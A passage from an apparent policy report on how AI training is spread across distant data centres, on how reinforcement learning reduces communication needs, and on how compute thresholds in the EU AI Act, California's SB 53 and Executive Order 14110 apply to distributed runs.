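Microsoft has built the best-known long-distance network for training. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that the company's second Fairwater data centre, in Atlanta, began operating in October 2025. The first is in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Dedicated fibre connects the two, and Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the network also includes older AI supercomputers.

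Earlier in 2025, Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said this network supported up to 400 terabits per second, or 50 terabytes per second. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters, so its gradient takes up 4 terabytes at 2 bytes per number. If one training run could use the network's full capacity, a gradient of that size would cross in 0.08 seconds.

Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that Microsoft installed about 120,000 miles of new fibre in the United States in a year. That figure counts every strand separately, so a single cable of about 170 strands between Wisconsin and Atlanta would account for all of it.

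In TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"*, Microsoft manager Alistair Speirs called Fairwater "a network of sites" supporting one job. He was describing what the network was built to do, which isn't evidence of a finished run. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* reported in June 2026 that Microsoft had just finished its first data centre at Fairwater's Wisconsin site, seven months after announcing the linked system. Part of the site may have worked earlier, but a very large run across both Fairwater sites in 2025 seems unlikely.

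Meta's Prometheus has a clearer connection to finished models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes hundreds of thousands of chips in several connected buildings in New Albany, Ohio. Some of the buildings are ordinary data centres, some were designed for AI, and others are structures Meta could put up quickly. Two years earlier, the site was a conventional data centre handling web traffic. Meta has finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models, including Muse Wonder, its new frontier model. Lee and colleagues say the buildings function "as a single machine", so individual training runs probably spanned several of them, as Llama 4's did.

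The Muse runs also show that conventional training can cope with frequent failures. Lee and colleagues report an interruption about every 47,000 chip-hours, close to the rate in the Llama 3 run. A run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted every 28 minutes at that rate. Even so, the system spent more than 85% of its time on useful work during pre-training, the main stage of learning from text. Failures might eventually push companies towards methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo, but Meta has managed without such methods so far.

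Meta is planning much larger links between sites. Its *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network design that can carry 16,000 to 48,000 Tbps between a pair of regions. That is about three to eight times the 6,000 Tbps per link that Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run needs, and that plan looked like an extreme case. Meta says its newest equipment carries 51.2 Tbps per pair of fibres, so the design would need about 310 to 940 pairs.

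Other companies can increasingly buy such networks ready-made. The industry calls them "scale-across" networks. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) uses the term for extending one training network across separate buildings, campuses or distant data centres, and promotes a product for doing so. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported in November that Google, Cisco and Marvell were also working on scale-across networking between regions. Smaller companies are customers too. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a system in which one of them, WhiteFiber, joins data centres over 83 kilometres of fibre at 136 Tbps.

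### Two clusters 9,000 miles apart

All these networks deal with distance by supplying more bandwidth. In November 2026, the AI company Core Automation instead trained a model of about 32 billion parameters over a link of only 25 gigabits per second, which joined two clusters roughly 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometres) apart. It reported slightly better results than with standard training.

The model's gradient, at 2 bytes per number, would take about 20 seconds to cross that link. Light makes the journey in 0.07 seconds, so bandwidth is again a much bigger obstacle than distance. Exchanging full updates every 100 steps would reduce the average transfer time to 0.2 seconds per step, and compression would reduce it further.

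The table shows how small this link is compared with those of the largest companies. The last column gives how long each link would take to carry a 4-terabyte gradient, the size of Llama 4 Behemoth's.

| Project | Owner or operator | Distance | Link speed | Time for 4 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta | Probably under 17 km | A third to an eighth of what the chips could send | Unknown |
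| NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter test | Oracle owned the sites, NVIDIA ran the test | 1,000 km | Unknown | Unknown |
| Fairwater, Wisconsin to Atlanta | Microsoft | 1,100 km | Up to 400 Tbps across the network | 0.08 seconds |
| Meta's design for links between regions | Meta | Up to hundreds of km | 16,000 to 48,000 Tbps | 0.002 seconds or less |
| WhiteFiber's linked data centres | WhiteFiber | 83 km | 136 Tbps | 0.24 seconds |
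| Core Automation's run | Core Automation ran it | 14,500 km | 0.025 Tbps | 21 minutes |

Core Automation's slightly better result has a precedent. In the largest models that Charles and colleagues trained, DiLoCo with two replicas also did slightly better than data parallelism. If Core Automation used a similar method with one replica per cluster, its result extends that pattern to a model three times as large as their largest. But the gain may come from the outer optimiser, which would also help a single cluster. A distributed run would show that distance does not worsen the result only if it matched a centralised run that used the same optimiser.

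Core Automation's result suggests that training over long distances doesn't inevitably cause the loss of quality Palanciyan and colleagues found. But the run used two well-connected clusters, which is the easiest case, and it was small by frontier standards. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a quarter of Covenant-72B's total and about a four-thousandth of Grok 4's.

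### Why companies spread out and why campuses keep growing

In September 2024, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros argued in *Multi-Datacenter Training* that construction times, permits, regulation and power supply were pushing synchronous training at a single site towards its limits. They were right that developers would link sites. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) says the company's plans for AI clusters had outgrown its existing campuses, even counting the undeveloped land next to them. Li and colleagues write that electricity demand and grid limits are forcing Meta to expand across regions.

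A single site becomes harder to power as it grows. Epoch AI quotes John Ketchum, head of the American utility NextEra, as saying that some places could readily supply a gigawatt but that 5 gigawatts would "take some work". A company can generate its own power, but Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre that would generate more than a gigawatt off the grid. A very large site can also make the grid less stable, particularly if its demand fluctuates unpredictably.

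Local opposition is another obstacle, although it doesn't clearly favour spreading out. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March 2026 Gallup poll in which 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Smaller sites might provoke less resistance, but a company building ten of them has to win over ten communities.

Meanwhile, single sites have kept growing. Patel and colleagues described clusters of 100,000 chips as the largest of 2024. Two years later, Colossus 2 had the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Companies have been linking sites as well as building larger ones, and when Meta needs another site, it looks first near those it already has.

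Meta can connect buildings up to 10 kilometres apart with fairly simple optical modules. Beyond that, it needs equipment to combine many signals on each fibre and amplify them. Beyond about 150 kilometres, it also needs amplifier stations along the route, which take time to build and require permits. Meta's first links were short enough to avoid those stations, but a single pair of sites needed twice the capacity of the global network that Meta had built over the previous ten years. Li and colleagues found that messages between regions got lost more than 20 times as often as messages within a building.

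The best way to divide the work over a slow link also depends on the model. Li and colleagues tested this on two clusters whose connection could carry only a sixteenth of what the chips could send. A conventional model with 17 billion parameters trained about 28% faster with data parallelism across the slow link than with pipeline parallelism. For a 40-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was about 49% faster, because extra experts enlarge the gradients that data parallelism sends but not the activations that pipeline parallelism sends.

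These tests used at most 128 chips. The differences were smaller in simulations of a conventional model on 100,000 chips, where pipeline parallelism was at most 6.6% slower. Still, data parallelism isn't always the right choice between sites, and a company that changes its model may have to rearrange its training. A poor arrangement slows training less on a well-connected campus.

Meta doesn't use low-communication training to get around these problems. Li and colleagues considered only methods that leave the result of training unchanged, because others would interfere with the work of the teams that tune and debug the models. Meta's choice fits the earlier cost comparison, in which a 10% increase in computation cost far more than the fibre. Google's experiment across four regions shows that Google has an alternative if it ever needs one.

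### More sites without more owners

Most of this spreading has happened inside the same few companies. Prometheus occupies several buildings, all of them Meta's. *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) reports 88 new data centres for Microsoft alone. A government that wants one of these companies to disclose or stop a training run still has only one company to contact, however many sites the run uses.

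Counting sites therefore understates how concentrated the hardware is. Converge Digest's *HOTI25 Meta Highlights 600K GPUs, Custom Chips, Next-Gen Fabrics* put Meta's fleet at more than 600,000 H100-equivalents during 2025. That is about 4% of the world total at the end of the year, compared with less than 2% for the largest single data centre. Meta's share at the end of the year was probably higher, because it kept adding chips.

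Individual sites may also hold more chips in future. Lee and colleagues expect Prometheus to reach about a million. If these all matched the GB200 chips in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan, they would equal about 2.5 million H100s, or 16% of the 2025 world total, although that total will have grown considerably by then. In November 2026, Epoch AI's list of the largest AI sites included 76 in operation and 20 under construction. An overseer could manage to follow these 96 sites, which have even fewer owners.

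The company that owns a data centre isn't always the one training the model. NVIDIA ran its 1,000-kilometre test in Oracle's data centres. Microsoft's Fairwater network serves OpenAI as well as Microsoft's own AI teams, according to TechInformed. An overseer could learn from Microsoft where the chips are and who is using them, but might have to ask OpenAI what it is training.

Compute structuring, in which a developer splits one training run between clusters rented from different owners, is harder to govern. Links of hundreds of terabits per second need special equipment and a lot of fibre at both ends, so both owners would have to cooperate and would know about each other. A 25-gigabit-per-second link like Core Automation's is only two and a half times as fast as a good business internet connection, so a customer could plausibly arrange one without telling either owner about the other cluster.

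## How reinforcement learning changes the need for communication

The runs described so far were mostly pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and learns from its scores. During RL, chips spend much of their time generating the text of these attempts, which needs far less communication than updating the model's weights.

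### One step of reinforcement learning

In a common form of RL for language models, each step has five parts:

1. Chips called generators run the current model and write several attempts at each problem.
2. A program scores every attempt, for example by checking the final answer or running tests on the code.
3. A second group of chips, the trainer, subtracts the average score for that problem from each attempt's score. The difference is the attempt's advantage.
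4. The trainer changes the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the generators.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25, so the first attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

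Generators can be far apart because attempts don't depend on one another and are small once finished. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from Prime Intellect, used 4,096 attempts per step. These would take up 164 megabytes at 10,000 tokens each and 4 bytes per token, compared with 64 gigabytes for the model's weights. Generators also need less memory than trainers because they don't store gradients. Kryś and colleagues give the example of an Apple desktop with 512 gigabytes of memory, which can run the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, but only if its weights are stored at well under 16 bits each.

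The trainer still has to calculate a gradient for the whole model and combine the results from all its chips at every update, as in pretraining.

Learning from an attempt takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, but generation usually takes longer. The model writes one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts generation at over 70% of the running time when models learn multi-step tasks that involve tool use.

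### Learning from a slightly old model

In asynchronous RL, the generators keep producing attempts with the old weights while the trainer works, so they don't sit idle after every step. The trainer therefore learns from attempts by a model that is a few steps out of date. This also gives new weights time to cross a slow link.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested how much delay a model with 1.5 billion parameters could tolerate. With delays of up to four steps, its scores rose as quickly as without any delay. An older version of the model can still find correct solutions that are worth learning from. The test covered one small model on short problems, so larger models might tolerate less delay.

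Generators can change weights partway through an attempt. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that briefly pauses generation, loads the new weights and continues the same attempt. Without these updates, a long task might finish with a very old model. The system also discards attempts generated by too many versions of the model.

### Sending out the new weights

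The main communication cost is sending the weights to the generators. A 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 64 gigabytes, or 512 gigabits. Over a link of 100 megabits per second, that takes

512 ÷ 0.1 = 5,120 seconds, or about 85 minutes.

Sending a model with a trillion parameters would take 44 hours, far too long to do at every step. But each RL step changes very few of the stored weights. In the table, sending only the changes is assumed to make the message 100 times smaller.

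| Model and message | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters, all weights | 64 GB | 85 minutes | 51 seconds |
| 32 billion parameters, changes only | 0.64 GB | 51 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 1 trillion parameters, all weights | 2,000 GB | 44 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, changes only | 20 GB | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |

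Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain why so few weights change at each step. In the usual 16-bit format, a change is lost unless it is at least about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that minimum is about 0.00008, but a typical RL update is about 0.000003, so the stored value stays the same. The trainer keeps a more precise copy, where small changes add up until they are large enough to alter the 16-bit value, which might take 26 steps in the same direction. In models with up to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

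Sending only the changes therefore gives the generators exactly the same weights as sending the full model, whereas the compression methods used in pretraining lose information. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this shrank the message from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports a lossless reduction of about 100-fold.

Jiang and colleagues tested this at a larger scale between two Amazon data-centre regions. Sending a full trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes, while sending only the changed weights took 150 to 300 seconds. They assumed that 3% or 5% of the weights changed, more than the 1 to 2% they measured in real training, so the usual saving may be larger.

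Pretraining wouldn't benefit nearly as much. Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *AuroraRL* that pretraining uses learning rates about 100 times higher than RL does, so many more updates would be large enough to register. RL developers can't easily raise their rates to match, since Miahi and Belilovsky found that training became unstable above about 0.000005.

Ruan and colleagues trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions over ordinary links, and came within 9% of the speed of a single well-connected data centre.

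Model updating can also be spread across sites. Miahi and Belilovsky combined DiLoCo with a rule that sends only changes large enough to register and saves the rest for later. The method performed as well as ordinary DiLoCo on four models learning mathematics, and in the largest test it sent less than a seventeenth as much data. This evidence is early and comes from small models, and the larger cross-region runs described below kept the trainer in one place.

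### INTELLECT-2 and INTELLECT-3

INTELLECT-2 is the best-documented project to do RL on strangers' computers. Prime Intellect ran the trainer on its own trusted cluster, and contributors generated attempts at problems on whatever suitable chips they had. Relay servers passed the weights on, so the trainer didn't have to send a copy to every contributor. Each broadcast took about 14 minutes, at an average of 590 megabits per second. The trainer took about 22 minutes per step, so it could keep working on earlier attempts during the broadcast.

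Checking contributors' work was much easier than in Covenant's pretraining run. While producing text, each generator recorded a kind of fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. A validator could then process the finished text all at once and compare fingerprints, which was up to 100 times faster than generating the text. A fixed formula also chose the contributors' problems, so they couldn't pick easy ones.

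Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much computing power as updating. This is partly because the system discarded groups of attempts that all had the same score. But if learning from a token takes three times as much arithmetic as generating it, a fourfold ratio implies that the generators wrote about 12 tokens for every one the trainer used. That seems like a lot of discarded work, so the ratio may partly reflect the capacity of the contributors' chips.

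The run worked as a system, but the model hardly improved. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a model that had already had extensive RL, and reported these scores:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, 2024 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Competition mathematics, 2025 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Programming | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| Following instructions | 83.4 | 81.5 |

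The largest gain amounts to less than one question on the 2024 mathematics test, which has only 30. Kryś and colleagues cite a later evaluation by Hochlehnert and others in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than QwQ-32B. They say the cause could be the decentralised training or problems with RL in general. Nobody ran the same training in one place for comparison, so we can't tell which it was from these results.

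Prime Intellect trained its next model, the 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3, for two months in a single cluster of 512 H200 chips with fast links. The software still separates generators from the trainer, so the company could presumably have put them in different places. Epoch AI thinks the run's success prepares the way for larger decentralised ones. The run also shows that a company founded to promote decentralised training found a single cluster more practical when it wanted a stronger model.

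### A trillion-parameter run across regions

The clearest example from 2026 is Composer 2, a programming model from the software company Cursor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the run used chips in three regions, with generators in the United States and Europe. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters.

After every step, the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights to ordinary cloud storage. Each group of generators downloaded them and rebuilt the full weights without a direct connection to the training cluster. The changes came to "a handful of gigabytes". Some of the other services failed during the run without stopping the trainer.

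*Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, by Fireworks AI, the company that ran the generators, gives figures for a similar setup. The average change was 2% of the full model's size, but total traffic fell by 94% rather than 98% because the generators also received occasional full copies. Fireworks AI sells this service, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that RL doesn't need a giant cluster.

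Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. Some of that gain came from further pretraining on code before the RL, but the scores still show that a developer can train a strong model this way.

The run spread beyond a single site but stayed within a small group of companies. Frontier developers have a reason to keep their own runs within such a group, because every group of generators needs the model's complete weights. Prime Intellect could send INTELLECT-2 to strangers because it planned to publish the model anyway. A company that keeps its weights secret would want its generators run by operators it can trust.

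### How much computing power goes to reinforcement learning

The largest developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power between pretraining, RL and generating training data, so there is no reliable current estimate for the frontier. The available evidence suggests that RL's share is large and growing.

- SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says OpenAI used the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, as the basis for o1, o3 and GPT-5. On that account, 18 months of progress came from later training.
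- Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing blog, reports Cursor's statement that RL for Composer 1.5 used more computing power than pretraining its base model. That is one specialised model.
- Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that the data supplier Scale AI now works mostly on RL. This describes demand for its services, not the use of chips.

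RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or chip time. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20% in RL. At the midpoints of those ranges, RL takes twice as much chip time per FLOP as pretraining, so a developer that divided its FLOP equally between the two would spend two-thirds of its chip time on RL.

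RL's share may not keep rising. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that RL gives poor returns. Ord estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much RL to match the benefit of letting a model use 100 times as much computing power on its answers. Epoch AI considers the data behind this thin.

Generating training data is even easier to spread out than RL, because the generators can use the same weights throughout. Prime Intellect has already done this over the internet in its SYNTHETIC-2 project.

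More RL lets a developer increase a run's total computation without a larger site. It doesn't by itself shrink the largest site the developer needs, because pretraining comes first and needs a site large enough to run it. If half of a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP were RL, the pretraining site would have to handle only 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a rule that counted only pretraining would leave out the other half.

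### Whether AI still needs giant supercomputers

Glenn Lockwood goes further in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), arguing that very large clusters are no longer essential even for pretraining. Lockwood describes the argument as part fact, part extrapolation and part opinion. Lockwood worked on training clusters at Microsoft before moving to the storage company VAST.

The main evidence is a comparison between two OpenAI models. One, evidently GPT-4.5, took enormous effort to train, cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o and disappeared from OpenAI's products within months. The other, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was much better received, and Lockwood infers that it was trained on a smaller, older cluster. On this account, companies are still finishing giant sites mostly because they planned them years ago.

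GPT-4.5 shows that a much larger model can be a poor product, but one model doesn't show that pretraining no longer brings worthwhile gains. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI had problems with pretraining and has since fixed them. The evidence about the reasoning model's cluster is indirect, and if SemiAnalysis is right about the model's origins, the model depended on GPT-4o's pretraining.

Lockwood has better evidence on how developers use clusters now. In data from a couple of dozen production runs, developers seemed to prefer training moderately sized models for hours or days over training huge ones for months. Short runs need fewer night shifts, and failures show up sooner. But Lockwood acknowledges that a preference for short runs is a reason to want a large cluster, because a run that takes a month on 10,000 chips could take three days on 100,000.

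Distance also matters more in shorter runs. In the earlier example of DeepSeek-V3 trained at two sites, the 0.2-second exchange hardly mattered. If the run had to finish in three days instead of 100, with the same batches, the sites would have only 1.1 seconds between updates, so the exchange would add nearly a fifth to the training time. More fibre would fix this, but a home connection would be even less adequate than before.

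The RL runs that spread across regions all started from models that someone else had pretrained. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B and Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. Better pretraining also seems to make RL more effective. When Cursor gave a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, the versions that predicted code better also scored higher after the same amount of RL. Fireworks AI, which has reason to play down large clusters, concedes that they can be the right choice for pretraining.

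## Which legal rules depend on the size or location of a training cluster

Reinforcement learning and faster links between sites make it easier to spread out a training run. Whether that weakens a legal duty depends on what triggers the duty. Some duties apply once a model's training passes a certain amount of computation, wherever the chips are. Others apply once someone has a large enough cluster in one place, so a company that splits the same chips among several buildings might avoid them.

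Most of the examples come from three sets of rules. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced reporting requirements for large models and clusters in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force.

| Trigger | Example | One company trains across several sites | Many parties contribute hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
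| Total computation used to train a model | AI Act, SB 53, order 14110's duty on developers | The duty still applies | It applies if an organiser counts as the developer |
| Capacity of a cluster | Order 14110's duty on cluster owners | It applies only to sites that are large enough on their own | Few contributors, if any, are large enough |
| Speed of a cluster's network | The same duty | A fast link doesn't turn two sites into one cluster | Internet connections are far too slow to count |
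| Chips bought or held | Export controls | They still apply | They apply to new sales, but not to chips people already own |
| Identity of the developer | SB 53's extra duties on large developers | The duty still applies | It fails if nobody is in charge, or if the organiser is a small company |

### Adding up a model's computation

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the legal text as of 27 July 2026, still includes this threshold after the year's amendments to the Act. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

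Because the threshold applies to the total, a developer has to add up all its sites. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the computation, N is the number of chips, L is the time in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed the chips achieve. Suppose a company trains one model at three sites for 60 days. Each site has 2,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, so it performs

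2,000 × 5.18 million × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

Together the sites perform 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is above the threshold although no single site is.

The guidelines also cover low-communication training fairly directly. If a developer makes a model by averaging several sets of weights, the computation used to train all of them counts. A developer using DiLoCo therefore can't treat each replica as a separate model. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the Act.

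If machines join and leave during a run, the developer can still calculate the total computation by working it out for each period and adding the periods together. The estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%. Pluralis measured a total about a fifth higher than the usual formula gives, so either figure would probably have been accurate enough.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the total includes the computation used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. If a developer generates 100 samples for private use and trains on only the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The computation for a model's attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts in the same way. Generating synthetic data that anyone can download doesn't count, however, so a volunteer network could generate and publish a great deal of training data without adding to the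 total of any model that later used it.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Its definition of a frontier model, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't mention clusters, networks or locations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases such a model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

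Order 14110 used the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> for its reporting duty on developers, with a lower one of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. This duty would still have applied if training had been split across several sites, as the duties in the AI Act and SB 53 do.

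### Where current models fall

No model trained over the public internet has come near these thresholds. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the AI Act's systemic-risk duties. It did pass 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model, which brings lighter duties. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B used less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

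If the compute used in training runs over the internet grew fivefold a year from March 2026, roughly the pace between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, it would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in early 2028 and 10<sup>26</sup> in mid-2029. At the 20-fold annual rate that Epoch AI found in 2025, it would pass both by the end of 2027.

Some companies' leading models may be below the compute threshold in California's SB 53. Anthropic's chief architect said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If that figure covers all their training, those models wouldn't be frontier models under SB 53, even if Anthropic trained each of them in one building.

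The EU faces pressure to raise its threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one. It had planned a review, which *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists among its priorities for the year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines.

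The threshold also affects how easily anyone could notice an undeclared run. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, which draw roughly 3.6 megawatts before cooling. A site of that size is inconspicuous even if the developer does not split the run. A higher threshold would exclude many models, but the runs it still covered would be easier to notice.

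### Who counts as the developer

A duty on a developer is only useful if someone can identify the developer. That is easy when Google trains a model at four sites. When a consortium has a model built by many people or organisations and puts it on the market, the European Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator, although it might be the consortium itself in some cases. On this reading, Covenant AI and Pluralis would probably both have been providers, and the people who lent them chips would not.

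SB 53 reaches a similar result through its definition of a "frontier developer", which is a person who has trained a frontier model, or started its training, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. An organiser that directs everyone's chips arguably uses all of them, but a contributor with one server does not. If there is no organiser, both laws may apply to nobody. Kryś and colleagues add that a government would also have nobody to order to stop the run.

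SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, together with that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. A start-up that organised a huge training run on volunteers' computers would still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not have these extra duties. The revenue test spares small companies that can't afford much paperwork, but it is based on the assumption that only rich companies can train frontier models, which decentralised training would undermine if it ever reached the frontier.

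Companies can also split a model's training over time, as when Cursor did reinforcement learning on a model that another company had pretrained. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another's model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. SB 53 counts the original run along with later changes, but it also refers to the computing power the developer itself has used, so it is unclear whether a company in Cursor's position would have to count another company's pretraining.

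### Rules that look for one large cluster

Order 14110's second reporting duty fell on anyone who acquired, built or owned a large computing cluster. They had to report its location and capacity. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) defined such a cluster by three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The machines were together in a single data centre.
- A network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
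- They could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second when training AI.

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second, so the limit was about 100,000 H100s, or half as many if 8-bit operations counted.

Under this definition, Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta would have been two clusters, no matter how fast the fibre between them was. It is less clear how the definition would have applied to Meta's Prometheus, which occupies several neighbouring buildings.

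For companies this large, the distinction might not have mattered much. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run, the smallest of the 23 sites would have about 300 megawatts, enough for 1,500 racks. At the plan's speeds, those racks could perform about 5.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, more than five times the limit. The owner would have had to report all 23 sites, but the cluster reports would not have shown that they were training the same model. Sites below the limit wouldn't have appeared in the reports, and a volunteer's machine would have been thousands of times too small.

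The cluster duty didn't fit the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold well, even for training in one building. A cluster just under the limit, running at 30% of its peak speed, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 39 days. The model's developer would have had to report the training, but the cluster's owner wouldn't have had to report the cluster.

The Commerce Department surveyed developers in January 2024 and proposed permanent rules that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required quarterly reports that included plans for the following six months. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* lists the same computing threshold as the order, 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, but a network speed of 300 gigabits per second, three times the order's figure. The department never finalised the rule.

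Links between H100 servers carry up to 400 gigabits per second per chip, so ordinary H100 clusters would still have met the higher figure. But raising the figure would have made low-communication training harder to catch. A speed requirement helps separate training clusters from other data centres only while training needs fast links. Google has since trained a model across four regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Each site presumably had fast links inside it, but researchers are trying to reduce the need for those too.

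The part of the order most vulnerable to distributed training concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring those companies to report foreigners who used their services to train large models. Until the department set its own conditions, a model counted only if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and ran on a cluster that met the definition above. Training spread across smaller sites would have fallen outside the rule regardless of its total computation.

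### The worry about divided runs

An AI developer could try to avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a training run between several providers, which is called compute structuring. Banks have to watch for a similar tactic, in which customers split a large deposit into several small ones, each below the amount that the bank must report.

The legal effect of dividing a training run depends on the rule. Under the AI Act or SB 53, dividing a run doesn't change its total compute, so a developer that didn't disclose the run would be breaking the law. Enforcement would be difficult, because the developer may be the only party that knows the total. Under a rule that applies to each cluster or cloud account separately, the developer might not be breaking any law.

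Legislators could close part of that gap by counting all the sites that one company owns or rents together, much as SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. That wouldn't catch a developer that hid its connection to some sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, evaluates how feasible such evasion is and recommends countermeasures, including chip tracking and whistleblower protection.

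Kryś and colleagues think low-communication methods make dividing a run much more feasible than before, but they are unsure whether anyone will do it. A leading company that sells its models to millions of people would have a lot to lose and little to gain. Developers who are already willing to break the rules are a greater concern, though they would have to accept extra computation, slower progress and more ways for the run to fail.

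### Whether compute thresholds can last

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, AI policy writer Dean Ball argued against relying on compute thresholds. Ball wrote the essay soon after California's governor in 2024 vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. It uses "decentralized" for any training across several data centres, which Kryś and colleagues would call "distributed".

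Part of Ball's case applies wherever a model is trained. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies and legislators have to raise it. But developers learn to do more with the same computation, so a higher threshold misses capable models. Ball points out that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests. SB 1047 would probably also have missed OpenAI's first reasoning models, which improve by using more computation on each answer. The low figures for recent Claude models suggest Ball was right about this.

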